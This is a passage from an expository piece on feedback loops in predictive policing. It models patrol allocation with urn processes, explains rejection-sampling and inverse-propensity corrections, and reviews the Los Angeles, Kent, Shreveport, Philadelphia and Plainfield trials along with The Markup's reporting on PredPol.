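The top row applies on days when the officer visits A, which add $a$ records for A and $b$ for B. The bottom row applies on days when the officer visits B, which add $c$ records for A and $d$ for B.

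Let $x$ be A's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes to A. Renlund shows that the expected change in $x$ at the next draw is proportional to

$$f(x) = (c+d-a-b)\,x^2 + (a-2c-d)\,x + c$$

The share $x$ tends to rise where $f$ is positive and fall where it is negative. The steps get smaller as the urn fills, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. Renlund proves that $x$ always settles, and that with one exception it settles at a point where $f$ is zero. If there are two such points between 0 and 1, it settles at the one where $f$ slopes downwards, because $x$ tends to return there after a small move in either direction. The starting balls don't affect where it settles.

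The exception is an urn with $a = d$ and $b = c = 0$. Then $f$ is zero everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and the starting balls matter a great deal.

### Equal crime rates

This exceptional urn describes two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and a department that records only discovered incidents. Suppose a visit to either neighbourhood adds one ball of that neighbourhood's colour. If the urn holds $n_A$ balls for A out of $N$, so that $x = n_A/N$, the expected share after the next draw is

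$$x \cdot \frac{n_A + 1}{N+1} + (1-x)\cdot\frac{n_A}{N+1} = \frac{n_A + x}{N+1} = x$$

On average the share stays where it is. In a single run, it changes by less and less each day and settles at a value that differs from run to run. Over many runs, the final shares would follow a Beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with the starting counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$, as its parameters.

Ensign and colleagues took starting counts from the Oakland drug records, with 609 past incidents in the first neighbourhood and 379 in the second. The first neighbourhood's final share follows a Beta(609, 379) distribution, with a mean of 61.6% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. It has a 95% chance of ending between roughly 59% and 65%. The correct share is 50%, and the chance of ending at or below that is less than one in a billion.

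The loop never removes the error that was there at the start, but the average error doesn't grow either, so strictly speaking this isn't a runaway loop. An officer could patrol for fifty years, record every crime honestly, and still have records showing about 62% of the crime in one of two identical neighbourhoods.

With fewer starting records, luck matters more. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) uses the same urn to model people whom the courts score repeatedly. Each high-risk rating raises a defendant's chance of getting another, for instance because they lost a job while detained. The simulated defendants all start out identical, with a 50% chance of a high-risk rating and one ball of each colour in the urn. When each rating adds a tenth of a ball,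 the long-run chances follow Beta(10, 10) and mostly stay near 50%. When each rating adds ten balls, they follow Beta(0.1, 0.1), and most defendants end up close to 0 or 100%.

### Unequal crime rates with discovered incidents only

Now let the officer find $\lambda_A$ crimes on an average day in A and $\lambda_B$ on an average day in B, with more crime in A. The department still records only discovered incidents, so $a = \lambda_A$, $d = \lambda_B$ and $b = c = 0$. The quadratic becomes

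$$f(x) = (\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x\,(1-x)$$

This is positive for every share strictly between 0 and 1, so the share keeps rising until A has all the patrols, however small the difference in crime. If the officer has an 11% chance of finding a crime on a day in A and a 10% chance in B, A should get 52.4% of the patrols but in the long run gets 100%.

Starting from accurate records doesn't help. Suppose A has 52.4% of the balls, matching its share of crime. The officer goes there slightly more often than to B and also finds slightly more crime per visit, so about 54.8% of the new records come from A. The crime rate affects that figure twice, first through the choice of where to patrol and again through what the patrol finds.

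When daily crime counts vary, the share still goes to 0 or 1 if the two neighbourhoods' averages differ. *A Gaussian Process Approximation for a two-color Randomly Reinforced Urns* (Zhang, 2011) reviews this result for urns where the number of balls added is random.

The proof is about the long run, though, and the long run can be very long. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) gives the speed. After $n$ draws, the losing colour's share shrinks in proportion to

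$$n^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}$$

For rates of 11% and 10%, $\gamma$ is about 0.09. Halving B's share then takes about 2,000 times as many patrols as the department has already sent out, so no police force will ever send enough patrols for the runaway to finish.

A bigger difference in crime makes A's share of patrols grow faster, but the growth is still slow. Ensign and colleagues also use daily rates of 3.69 for A and 2.82 for B. At those rates, if A starts with the 609 records and B with the 379, A's share goes from 61.6% to about 66% in a year and 76% in ten years, ignoring chance. It would take around 770 years to reach 90%.

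Much of this slowness arises because the urn keeps every record forever, so each new record makes less difference. If the urn dropped balls after a year, as PredPol's program did with old records, A would reach 90% of patrols in three to four years with the same two crime rates. The theorem gives the direction of the drift, but its speed depends heavily on how much history the software uses. A department that shortens that history to be more responsive also speeds up the feedback loop.

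### Whether sending everyone to one place is a mistake

Someone could reasonably object that the urn works well here, because it identifies the neighbourhood with more crime and sends the officer there. Clinical trial designers use such urns, as Zhang notes, because they reduce the number of patients who get the worse treatment. If a police chief wanted one officer to find as many crimes as possible, the best plan would be to send that officer to A every day.

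Ensign and colleagues count the result as a failure because their target is a proportional allocation. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) prefer a different target, under which two people who commit the same crime in different districts should be equally likely to be caught. The right allocation then depends on how officers find offenders. If they stop people at random, patrols should be proportional to population, regardless of the crime rate. If they can go straight to the offenders, the department needs to know how many offenders each district has.

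Choosing another target doesn't correct the records, however. Once the patrols have moved to A, the database shows hardly any crime in B. Anyone who uses it later, perhaps to decide where to open a drug clinic or whether B has improved, will get the wrong answer.

### Adding reported incidents

Residents' reports arrive from both neighbourhoods every day, wherever the officer is. Suppose that reports also follow the true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and that the department gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight. A day in A then adds $2 \times 3.69 = 7.38$ records for A and 2.82 for B. A day in B adds 3.69 for A and $2 \times 2.82 = 5.64$ for B:

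$$\begin{pmatrix} 7.38 & 2.82 \\ 3.69 & 5.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Putting these into the formula for $f$ and setting it to zero gives

$$-0.87\,x^2 - 5.64\,x + 3.69 = 0$$

$$x = \frac{-5.64 + \sqrt{5.64^2 + 4 \times 0.87 \times 3.69}}{2 \times 0.87} \approx 0.599$$

The other root is negative, so it can't be a share. A's share of patrols settles at 59.9%, while its true share of crime is $3.69/6.51 = 56.7\%$.

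The arithmetic confirms this. With 59.9% of patrols, A averages 3.69 reports and $0.599 \times 3.69 = 2.21$ discoveries a day, or 5.90 records. B averages $2.82 + 0.401 \times 2.82 = 3.95$ records. A's share of the new records is 5.90 out of 9.85, or 59.9%, which matches its share of patrols, so the urn's proportions no longer change on average.

Reports turn an unlimited runaway into an error of about three percentage points. The size of the error depends on the weights. The share settles at 57.5% if the department counts each report four times as heavily as a discovery, and at about 79% if it counts a report only a tenth as heavily. As long as discoveries have any weight and the rates differ, the neighbourhood with more crime gets more than its share. Jorgensen and colleagues cite this form of the result as a warning about systems that use all recorded crime, not just reports.

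With reports alone there is no loop in this model, but the patrols depend entirely on who calls the police. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, and residents report 30% of it in A and 15% in B. The formula for $f$ then gives A a settled share of two thirds, however many discoveries the officer adds, as long as the officer finds crime equally fast in both places. So reports keep the split of patrols stable, but the split can be wrong, as it was for much of Bogotá.

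### Discarding some of what the officer finds

The drift comes from counting the patrol's location twice, and Ensign and colleagues found a simple way to cancel one of the two counts. When the officer discovers an incident, the department records it with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of the patrols. If A gets 80% of patrols, the department records each incident discovered in A with a probability of 20%, and each one discovered in B with a probability of 80%.

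Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two patrol shares. The expected number of records added for each neighbourhood is the chance of a visit, times the crimes found on a visit, times the chance of keeping each:

$$\text{A: } p_A \cdot \lambda_A \cdot p_B \qquad\qquad \text{B: } p_B \cdot \lambda_B \cdot p_A$$

Both expressions contain the product $p_A\,p_B$, which cancels when one is divided by the other. So the new records come in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ regardless of where the patrols have been going.

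With patrols split 80 to 20 and the rates of 3.69 and 2.82, the officer finds an average of 2.95 crimes a day in A and 0.56 in B. These raw counts put 84% of the crime in A. After the random discarding, an average of 0.59 crimes a day from A and 0.45 from B remain in the records, so A's share of the new records is 56.7%, which matches its true share of crime.

The expected change in the share is now proportional to $\lambda_A(1-x) - \lambda_B x$. This is positive when the share is below its true value and negative when it is above, so the share moves towards its true value. With equal crime rates it moves to 50%, and the starting counts of 609 and 379 no longer determine the outcome.

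Statisticians call this kind of procedure rejection sampling. It changes only the data going into the forecasting program, so a police force can use it with a product it has bought and can't see inside.

### Weighting by the chance of a visit

Survey statisticians solved a close relative of this problem decades earlier. A survey may deliberately include some people with a higher probability than others, for instance to get enough respondents from a small region. Simply adding up the answers would then give that region too much influence. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, trace the standard solution to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, which gives each sampled unit a weight inversely proportional to its probability of inclusion. If $y_k$ is the value for unit $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its probability of being in the sample $s$, the estimated total is

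$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \in s} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

A unit with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it is selected, to make up for the nine times in ten when it is not. In general, a unit with value $y_k$ and selection probability $\pi_k$ contributes $\pi_k \cdot y_k/\pi_k = y_k$ on average, so the estimate is right on average.

For patrols, the probability of inclusion is the chance that the department sends the officer to a neighbourhood. Machine-learning researchers call this probability a propensity, and use the same word for the chance that a website shows someone a given item. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each observation by its propensity, so on a day when the officer goes to A, each discovered crime counts as $1/p_A$ crimes. The average weighted count for A over all days is then $p_A \cdot \lambda_A / p_A = \lambda_A$, and likewise for B.

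The discarding rule is another form of this weighting. It keeps an incident from A with probability $p_B$, which equals $(p_A\,p_B) \times 1/p_A$, and an incident from B with probability $p_A$, which equals $(p_A\,p_B) \times 1/p_B$. Each is the inverse propensity multiplied by the shared factor $p_A\,p_B$. This factor keeps the result below 1, so the department can use it as a probability and give the program whole incidents. However, the records then give only the ratio of the two crime rates, whereas the weights would also give their level.

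The same reasoning extends to a city with many areas. If area $i$ has propensity $p_i$ and the least-visited area has propensity $p_{\min}$, the department can keep each incident from area $i$ with probability $p_{\min}/p_i$. Every area then contributes incidents in proportion to its own crime rate.

### Tests on the urn and on PredPol

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on simulated urns and then on PredPol's algorithm, ETAS, which they ran 300 times, simulating a year each time. Both showed the runaway with unfiltered discovered incidents but not with filtered ones, and with filtering the forecasts could approach the true rates. The PredPol test matters because the proof doesn't cover ETAS, which is more complicated than an urn.

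The formulas determine how much the filter can do in a given time. The table shows A's share of the patrols in an urn that keeps every record. The calculation starts from 609 and 379 records, uses daily rates of 3.69 and 2.82, and ignores chance. The correct share is 56.7%.

| What goes into the records | Start | After 1 year | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered incidents | 61.6% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 100% |
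| Discovered and reported incidents, equal weight | 61.6% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Discovered incidents, filtered | 61.6% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 56.7% |

After a year the filter has removed only about two of the five percentage points of starting error, because it corrects only new incidents and the 988 old ones stay in the urn. To get faster results, a department would have to drop its old records or correct them too. Correcting them requires the patrol probabilities from when officers made the records, which the department probably doesn't know.

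### Lopsided patrols and places that nobody visits

With patrols split evenly, the filter keeps only half of all discovered incidents. With a 90 to 10 split and the rates above, it keeps about 16%, and with a 99 to 1 split it keeps less than 2%, or about one incident every fifteen days. The filter is therefore slowest when the allocation is most distorted.

Using weights instead avoids discarding any data, but information about B is still scarce. At 99 to 1, the officer visits B fewer than four times in an average year, and each crime found there counts as a hundred. Even if the officer found exactly the average of 2.82 crimes on every visit, the estimate for the year would have a standard error of about 1.5, more than half of that average.

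The method fails when a propensity is zero, because weighting cannot correct for units that are never observed. Berger and Tillé (2009) state that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator requires every unit to have an inclusion probability above zero. *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* notes that unbiased estimation of the total is impossible when any unit's probability is zero.

This is a serious problem for PredPol as Los Angeles and Kent used it, because its daily list of twenty cells had no random element. For directed patrols, each listed cell has a propensity of 1 and every other cell has a propensity of 0. In the two-neighbourhood city, this is equivalent to an officer always going to the area with more records. The filter would then discard every incident from that area, because the other area's patrol share is zero. The records would therefore never change, and any errors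 in them would remain.

In practice, officers also pass through cells outside the boxes when they answer calls or drive elsewhere. Nobody knows how likely those cells are to be observed, though, and de Waal and Scholtus note that the probabilities must be known as well as non-zero. A department could fix this by drawing a few boxes at random. Suppose it fills eighteen boxes from the forecast and draws two more each day from 1,000 other cells. Each of those cells then has a known propensity of 0.002 and waits an average of 500 days for a visit. The estimates would be unbiased but extremely noisy, and the department would have to explain to its officers why they were patrolling quiet streets. Recommender systems also use random exploration, but showing someone an odd film does far less harm than sending a patrol to the wrong place.

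### Other ways to learn from partial observation

A companion paper, *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), treats a city with many officers and areas as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the player sees the payoff only of the machine they chose. In the model, each officer can catch one crime a day, and the goal is to minimise the number of crimes that nobody catches. The department can't observe that number, but it can observe how many officers caught nothing.

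The number of idle officers can stand in for the number of avoidable missed crimes. In their example, a department sends 1, 3 and 0 officers to three regions with 2, 1 and 4 crimes. Five crimes go uncaught, one in the first region and four in the third, and two officers in the second region are idle. With seven crimes and four officers, at least three crimes would have gone uncaught under any plan, so two of the misses were avoidable, the same as the number of idle officers. This works on any day, so a department that learns to avoid idle officers also learns to avoid missed crimes.

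Over $T$ days, with $k$ officers and $d$ regions, the resulting algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed deployment is guaranteed to grow no faster than $kd\sqrt{kT}$. Since this grows more slowly than $T$, the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero. If residents reported every crime, the bound would improve to $kd\sqrt{T \log k}$. For 400 officers, this reduces a factor of 20 to about 2.4, which gives some idea of how much the missing information weakens the guarantee. The paper leaves open the more realistic case between these two, where residents report some unknown fraction of crimes.

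Elzayn and colleagues wanted to avoid sending officers to places just to gather information, but they proved that this is impossible in general. Any method that is certain to find a fair allocation, whatever the pattern of crime, must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each area in turn. The problem becomes easier if daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, because each district is then described by a single number, its average. A day when all three officers in a district make an arrest shows only that there were at least three offenders, but the share of such days helps to estimate that average. Under this assumption, a method that uses the best fair allocation for its current estimates converges.

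In crime records from Philadelphia for 2006 to 2016, the counts in each district were close to Poisson, and the method converged quickly. Those records contain crimes reported to the police, so the test treats reported crime as all crime. The method uses the assumption in place of random patrols, and a department that relied on it would need to keep checking the assumption in the districts its officers rarely visit.

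### Uneven discovery and deterrence

The urn results all assume that officers find crime at its true rate in each neighbourhood. The filter stops the runaway by correcting for how often officers visit, but it doesn't correct for how much of the crime they notice on each visit. Suppose drug dealing is equally common in A and B, but happens on street corners in A and in private flats in B, so that an officer finds half as much per visit in B. A's share of the filtered records will settle at two thirds, although only half the dealing happens there. Officers who stop people more readily in one neighbourhood would produce the same error.

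The model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime, although other mathematical models of hot spots include deterrence. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) reviews one framework that multiplies the amount of crime at each place by a factor that equals 1 when there are no police and approaches 0 as their number grows.

Adding a simple version of this to the urn changes the result for discovered incidents. Suppose that a full-time patrol would prevent some fraction $\delta$ of a neighbourhood's crime, and a part-time patrol prevents proportionally less. As the patrols move to A, each visit there finds fewer crimes, while visits to the neglected B find more. The share stops short of 100% if a visit to a fully patrolled A finds less than a visit to an unpatrolled B:

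$$\lambda_A (1 - \delta) < \lambda_B$$

With rates of 3.69 and 2.82, this happens once $\delta$ is above about 24%. If a full-time patrol prevents half of the crime, A's share of patrols settles at 70%, even without the filter or any reports. That is well above the 56.7% of crime A would have with no patrols. The filter wouldn't recover 56.7% either, because it estimates the crime that remains while police are present. With the filter, A's share of patrols settles at 55%.

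So whether a real system runs away depends partly on how much crime a patrol prevents compared with how much it adds to the records. The model can't supply either number, and only a trial with real patrols can measure them.

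## Field trials in Los Angeles and Kent

A team that included PredPol's founders ran a field trial with the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. In early 2013, the team also tested the software's accuracy with the police in Kent, England. These tests were careful, but they validated the product only once, and police forces went on using it for about a decade.

### A random choice between two maps

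Mohler and colleagues ran a trial of the ETAS algorithm in three Los Angeles police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, for a total of 510 test days. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately produced maps with twenty boxes for every patrol shift. Once both sets were final, a random number generator determined which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical apart from the positions of the boxes, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew which kind they had.

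Earlier experiments on hot-spot patrols compared fixed places, some with extra patrols and some without. That design doesn't suit boxes that can move every shift, so the researchers randomised days instead. The same officers then dealt with the same local crime under both conditions, which avoided having to compare neighbourhoods that differed from each other.

The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on their maps and mostly put boxes on clusters of crime from the past week. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day and relied more on where known offenders lived and worked. None of the analysts the researchers checked was measurably more accurate than a simple map of the cells with the most crime in the past seven days. The trial therefore compared the algorithm with normal police practice, but not with a strong statistical method such as a hot-spot map with a year of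 data, which overtook PredPol by the end of most of the Baltimore simulations.

### Accuracy with and without patrols

The researchers ran silent tests so that patrols wouldn't distort the accuracy figures. In Kent, officers never saw either map. In Southwest, a daily draw decided whether officers got the algorithm's map or the analyst's, and the map they didn't get was tested silently.

The table shows the share of each division's target crimes that happened inside a box during its shift. In Los Angeles, the target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

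| Division | Did officers have the map? | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | No | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | No | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | No | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | Yes | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Foothill, Los Angeles | Yes | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| North Hollywood, Los Angeles | Yes | 3.4% | 1.6% |

These shares are small because the boxes covered very little land. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1% of crimes in Southwest and 0.1% in Kent. The algorithm did much better than random placement, and in the silent tests it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did.

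Southwest is the only division with figures for both patrolled and unpatrolled boxes. The algorithm's accuracy there was 4.7% without patrols and 3.9% with them, a relative fall of 17%. Mohler and colleagues had expected such a fall. If the patrols caused the fall, it is an example of a damping loop in a real police force.

But the two percentages come from only 46 crimes out of 986 and 38 out of 981. If patrols had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 1 point. So the patrols may have prevented half of the crime in the boxes, had no effect, or increased recorded crime there by a fifth, the increase Lum and Isaac assumed in their Oakland simulation. The analyst's steady 2% doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it comes from just 20 and 21 crimes.

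The researchers would have needed about 10,000 crimes under each condition, or more than six years of alternating maps in Southwest, to detect a fall of this size reliably. The trial was large enough to show that the algorithm forecast better than the analysts, but far too small to show the direction of the feedback.

### How much crime the patrols prevented

The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure comes from a regression of daily crime on the time officers spent in the boxes:

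$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of target crimes on day $i$ in division $j$, and $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes that officers spent in the boxes. The constant $\mu_j$ is the expected number of crimes if they spent no time there. The slope $\beta_k$ is the change in crime for each extra minute with map $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation.

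For the algorithm's map, the slope was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, this means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58. The standard error was 0.00043, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1% to 14%.

The same calculation for the analysts' maps gives a reduction of about 3.5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the algorithm is about twice as large, but, as Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, the data are too uncertain to show that the algorithm's reduction was larger.

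The 7.4% figure is also questionable because the random draw determined the map but not how many minutes officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there in their free time, and they have less of it on days with a lot of crime. Days with more patrolling could therefore have less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing algorithm days directly with analyst days would avoid this problem, but the difference is too small to detect. North Hollywood had 8.7 target crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Foothill had 346 crimes over 62 algorithm days and 347 over 62 analyst days.

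The regression also uses recorded crime, so it measures the crimes that patrols prevented minus any extra ones they added to the records. Police mostly learn of burglaries and car thefts from victims, so patrols probably add few of these to the records. But the trial doesn't provide the separate estimates of the two effects that are needed for the urn model.

### Boxes that stayed in place

The algorithm's boxes in Southwest moved slowly, although the researchers had expected the algorithm to follow crime as it moved around. On average, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day, 75% after fifteen days and 62% after thirty. Only 27% of the analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 3% after thirty days.

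This persistence doesn't prove there was a feedback loop, because some blocks really have more burglaries all year, and the algorithm's background rate is supposed to capture that. But a loop needs patrols to keep returning to the same places, and the algorithm's map sent them back far more often than the analyst's did.

Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box. At that rate, if a department used the software every day, a box that stayed on the list for a month would get about 15 hours of patrols. In the trial it would have got about half that, because officers had the algorithm's map on only about half the days. Any feedback loop would have been correspondingly weaker than in normal use.

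### Arrests in the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues reanalyzed the Los Angeles trial to see whether the algorithm's map changed who was arrested. They compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on days with and without the algorithm's map and found no detectable difference in the groups' shares, either across whole divisions or inside the mapped boxes.

The number of arrests inside the boxes did change. It roughly doubled:

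| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per crime, analyst | Arrests per crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The second North Hollywood count is adjusted for the smaller number of algorithm days. Total arrests in the three divisions did not go up, so the algorithm's map seems to have changed where officers made arrests more than how many they made. Officers spent only about 12% more time in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts', which can't explain a doubling.

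Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same there as in the comparison boxes in Southwest and North Hollywood, and clearly lower in Foothill. If the extra arrests had mostly been for offences officers discovered on patrol, this ratio should have gone up, because each such arrest adds one to both the arrests and the crimes. If a box had 100 crimes and 10 arrests, for example, five more arrests for drug offences discovered on patrol would bring the totals to 105 and 15, raising the ratio from 10% to 14%.

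However, the crime counts behind these ratios don't match those in the original trial. The arrest study reports 714 crimes in the algorithm's boxes in Foothill, while the original trial reported 22. The arrest study includes every type of crime, but that can't account for most of the gap, since the three target types made up more than half of the crime reported in Los Angeles. Until someone explains the difference, the ratios are weaker evidence than the raw arrest counts.

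The finding on ethnicity is also narrow. Officers arrested 182 Black people in the algorithm's boxes and 82 in the analysts', with the same adjustment for North Hollywood. Arrests of other groups rose by a similar proportion, within the limits of chance. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether arrests were already biased under both maps.

The extra arrests mostly couldn't feed back into later forecasts, because the algorithm used only reports of its three target crimes. A drug arrest in a box left its score unchanged. If a department had fed in all its arrests, twice as many new records would have come from the boxes that the algorithm had chosen. Brantingham and colleagues make a similar point, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" if the data change to arrests or to offences that depend on an officer's discretion.

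### What alternating days cannot show

The algorithm and the analysts used the same crime records. If a patrol on Monday changed what was recorded, both used the changed records on Tuesday, regardless of whose map the patrol had followed. The algorithm based each forecast on a year of reports, including those from days when officers had used the analyst's map.

Suppose regular patrols make residents of one block more willing to report thefts, so that recorded thefts there rise from two a month to four over half a year. The algorithm raises the block's score. The analyst sees more dots on the weekly map and puts a box there too. Because the algorithm's and the analyst's maps have shifted in the same direction, comparing them won't reveal the shift.

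The recorded crime on day $t$ can be written as

$$Y_t = b + \tau_{m(t)} + G_t$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\tau_{m(t)}$ is the same-day effect of whichever map officers had. The last term, $G_t$, is the accumulated effect of all earlier patrols on the records. The random draw takes no account of the past, so $G_t$ is the same on average for algorithm days and analyst days. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

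$$\tau_{\text{algorithm}} - \tau_{\text{analyst}}$$

Randomising days makes the comparison fair because it removes everything the two kinds of days have in common. That includes the accumulated effect of a slow feedback loop, which cancels out whether it is zero or enormous.

Mohler and colleagues were aware that one day's patrols might affect the next day's crime. They assumed the days were independent and cited evidence that a patrol's deterrent effect lasts only about two hours. For future trials, they suggested leaving buffer days between conditions or randomising by week. Either change would help with deterrence that lasts overnight but would do little about a crime record that stays in the algorithm's data for a year.

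The trial was also short compared with the year of past data the algorithm used. The longest run, in Southwest, lasted 239 days, so even on the last day about a third of the data came from before the trial began. In Foothill, where the trial lasted 172 days, more than half did.

To measure the accumulated effect, researchers would have to keep whole divisions on one map for a year or more, with each division's forecasts drawing only on its own records. Three divisions would be far too few. Another option is to record when and where officers actually patrol and include those data in future models, as Mohler and colleagues proposed for this purpose. The weighting methods for the urn would need the same information.

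### The researchers' ties to PredPol

Five of the seven people who wrote the paper on the trial had ties to PredPol. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded the company, and three others sat on its board of advisors. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the ties to PredPol. It also projects that the software could save Los Angeles $17 million a year.

The maps were assigned at random and officers did not know which kind they had, which limited how far anyone could influence the results. The ties matter more for choices in the analysis, such as estimating the effect from patrol minutes instead of comparing the days directly. An independent team could have checked those choices by repeating the trial. The two best-known trials by other researchers tested different software and found weaker results.

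### Trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012, the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomly assigned three districts to use forecasts and three to use ordinary hot-spot maps. The department had built its own model, which estimated each month how likely a property crime was in each block-sized cell. Its inputs included past property crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the trial and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

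The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because it had few districts and low, variable crime counts. The police also didn't keep up the patrols, and the labour they put in fell by more than 60% during the trial. In the first four months, when the effort was high, two of the forecast districts had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts, but the difference then disappeared. RAND couldn't tell whether the early difference came from the forecasts, the number of officers or what those officers did.

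The Philadelphia trial used HunchLab, a rival product that combined crime history with census data and the locations of places such as bus stops and schools. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues randomly divided twenty police districts into four groups (*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, 2020). In one group, officers heard about the predicted boxes at roll call. A second group also had a marked car that patrolled only around the boxes, and a third had an unmarked car that did the same. The fourth group policed as usual, without the software.

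Marked cars were associated with 31% fewer property crimes in and around the boxes, but the 95% interval runs from 73% fewer to 78% more, so the difference could be chance. Violent crime was higher with marked cars than without the software, but that difference could also be chance. The areas were so small that there was very little crime to measure. Over ninety days, the five districts without the software had only 68 property crimes in and around their boxes during the trial's daily eight-hour shift.

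The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials kept each district under one condition for a whole phase, which avoided some of the problem with alternating days. If patrols had gradually changed a district's records, the change would mostly have stayed in that district. But the Shreveport trial lasted seven months and each Philadelphia phase lasted three, and neither trial could reliably detect even the immediate effect on crime.

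Ratcliffe and colleagues reported HunchLab's accuracy only for the districts that didn't use it, because patrols might have distorted the figures in the others. HunchLab also added a little randomness when choosing among the highest-scoring cells, after officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place every day was boring. This is a limited form of exploration, because it doesn't send patrols to low-scoring cells.

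### PredPol after the trials

Police departments later often used PredPol in ways the trial had not tested. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) draws on 5.9 million predictions that reporters found on an unsecured server, covering 38 American police agencies. Four of the agencies used the software to predict drug crimes, although the company advised against it. One of them, Piscataway in New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions.

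The company's chief executive told The Markup that the software used crimes reported by victims, but experts and police officers said that the data also included incidents reported by officers. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that arrests at a low-income housing complex went into the algorithm along with emergency calls. The software produced 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. The deputy chief attributed the heavy police presence to other programmes, but patrols sent for any reason can distort a forecast if their arrests go into the data.

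Across the country, the predictions were mostly for places that police already visited. In all eleven jurisdictions that provided detailed arrest data, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had more arrests per head than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods also had a larger share of Black or Latino residents. The company replied that people in those areas reported more crime.

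The Markup then found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. This is some evidence against an immediate effect on arrests, but like the Los Angeles trial, the comparison could miss a longer-term effect. If earlier patrols had raised a neighbourhood's arrests on every day of the week, days with and without a prediction would still look alike.

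It is also unclear how often officers followed the predictions. In the trial, stops in a predicted box lasted 20 minutes on average. A later review by the Los Angeles police's inspector general found that officers had spent less than a minute at most predicted locations. If officers don't follow the predictions, a feedback loop is unlikely to start, but the software also can't reduce crime.

In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. According to The Markup, they also acknowledged that such forecasts could create a feedback loop. They developed a fairer but less accurate version. The company didn't adopt it or send the study to its customers, and said that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with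 the most victims.

The only independent test of PredPol's accuracy on live predictions in these records comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, which paid for the software but hardly used it. Officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes in 2018, and the department said even those visits were coincidences. This was in effect an unplanned ten-month test of predictions that police did not act on. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that 0.6% of robbery and aggravated assault predictions came true, and 0.1% of burglary predictions.

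The Plainfield percentages are the share of boxes in which the predicted crime happened, while the 4.7% from Los Angeles is the share of crimes that happened in a box, so the two can't be compared directly. On the Los Angeles measure, Plainfield scored 10%, with 34 of 336 crimes happening in a box. On the Plainfield measure, the Los Angeles trial did little better. The algorithm drew about 4,680 boxes on the silent days in Southwest, and 46 crimes happened in them, so at most 1% of the boxes had a target crime. An officer sent to a box in either city would almost always have found no burglary there.

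Because officers mostly ignored the Plainfield boxes, the test provides no evidence about feedback. The Markup found no matching crimes in the boxes that officers did visit, but there were too few visits to draw a conclusion.

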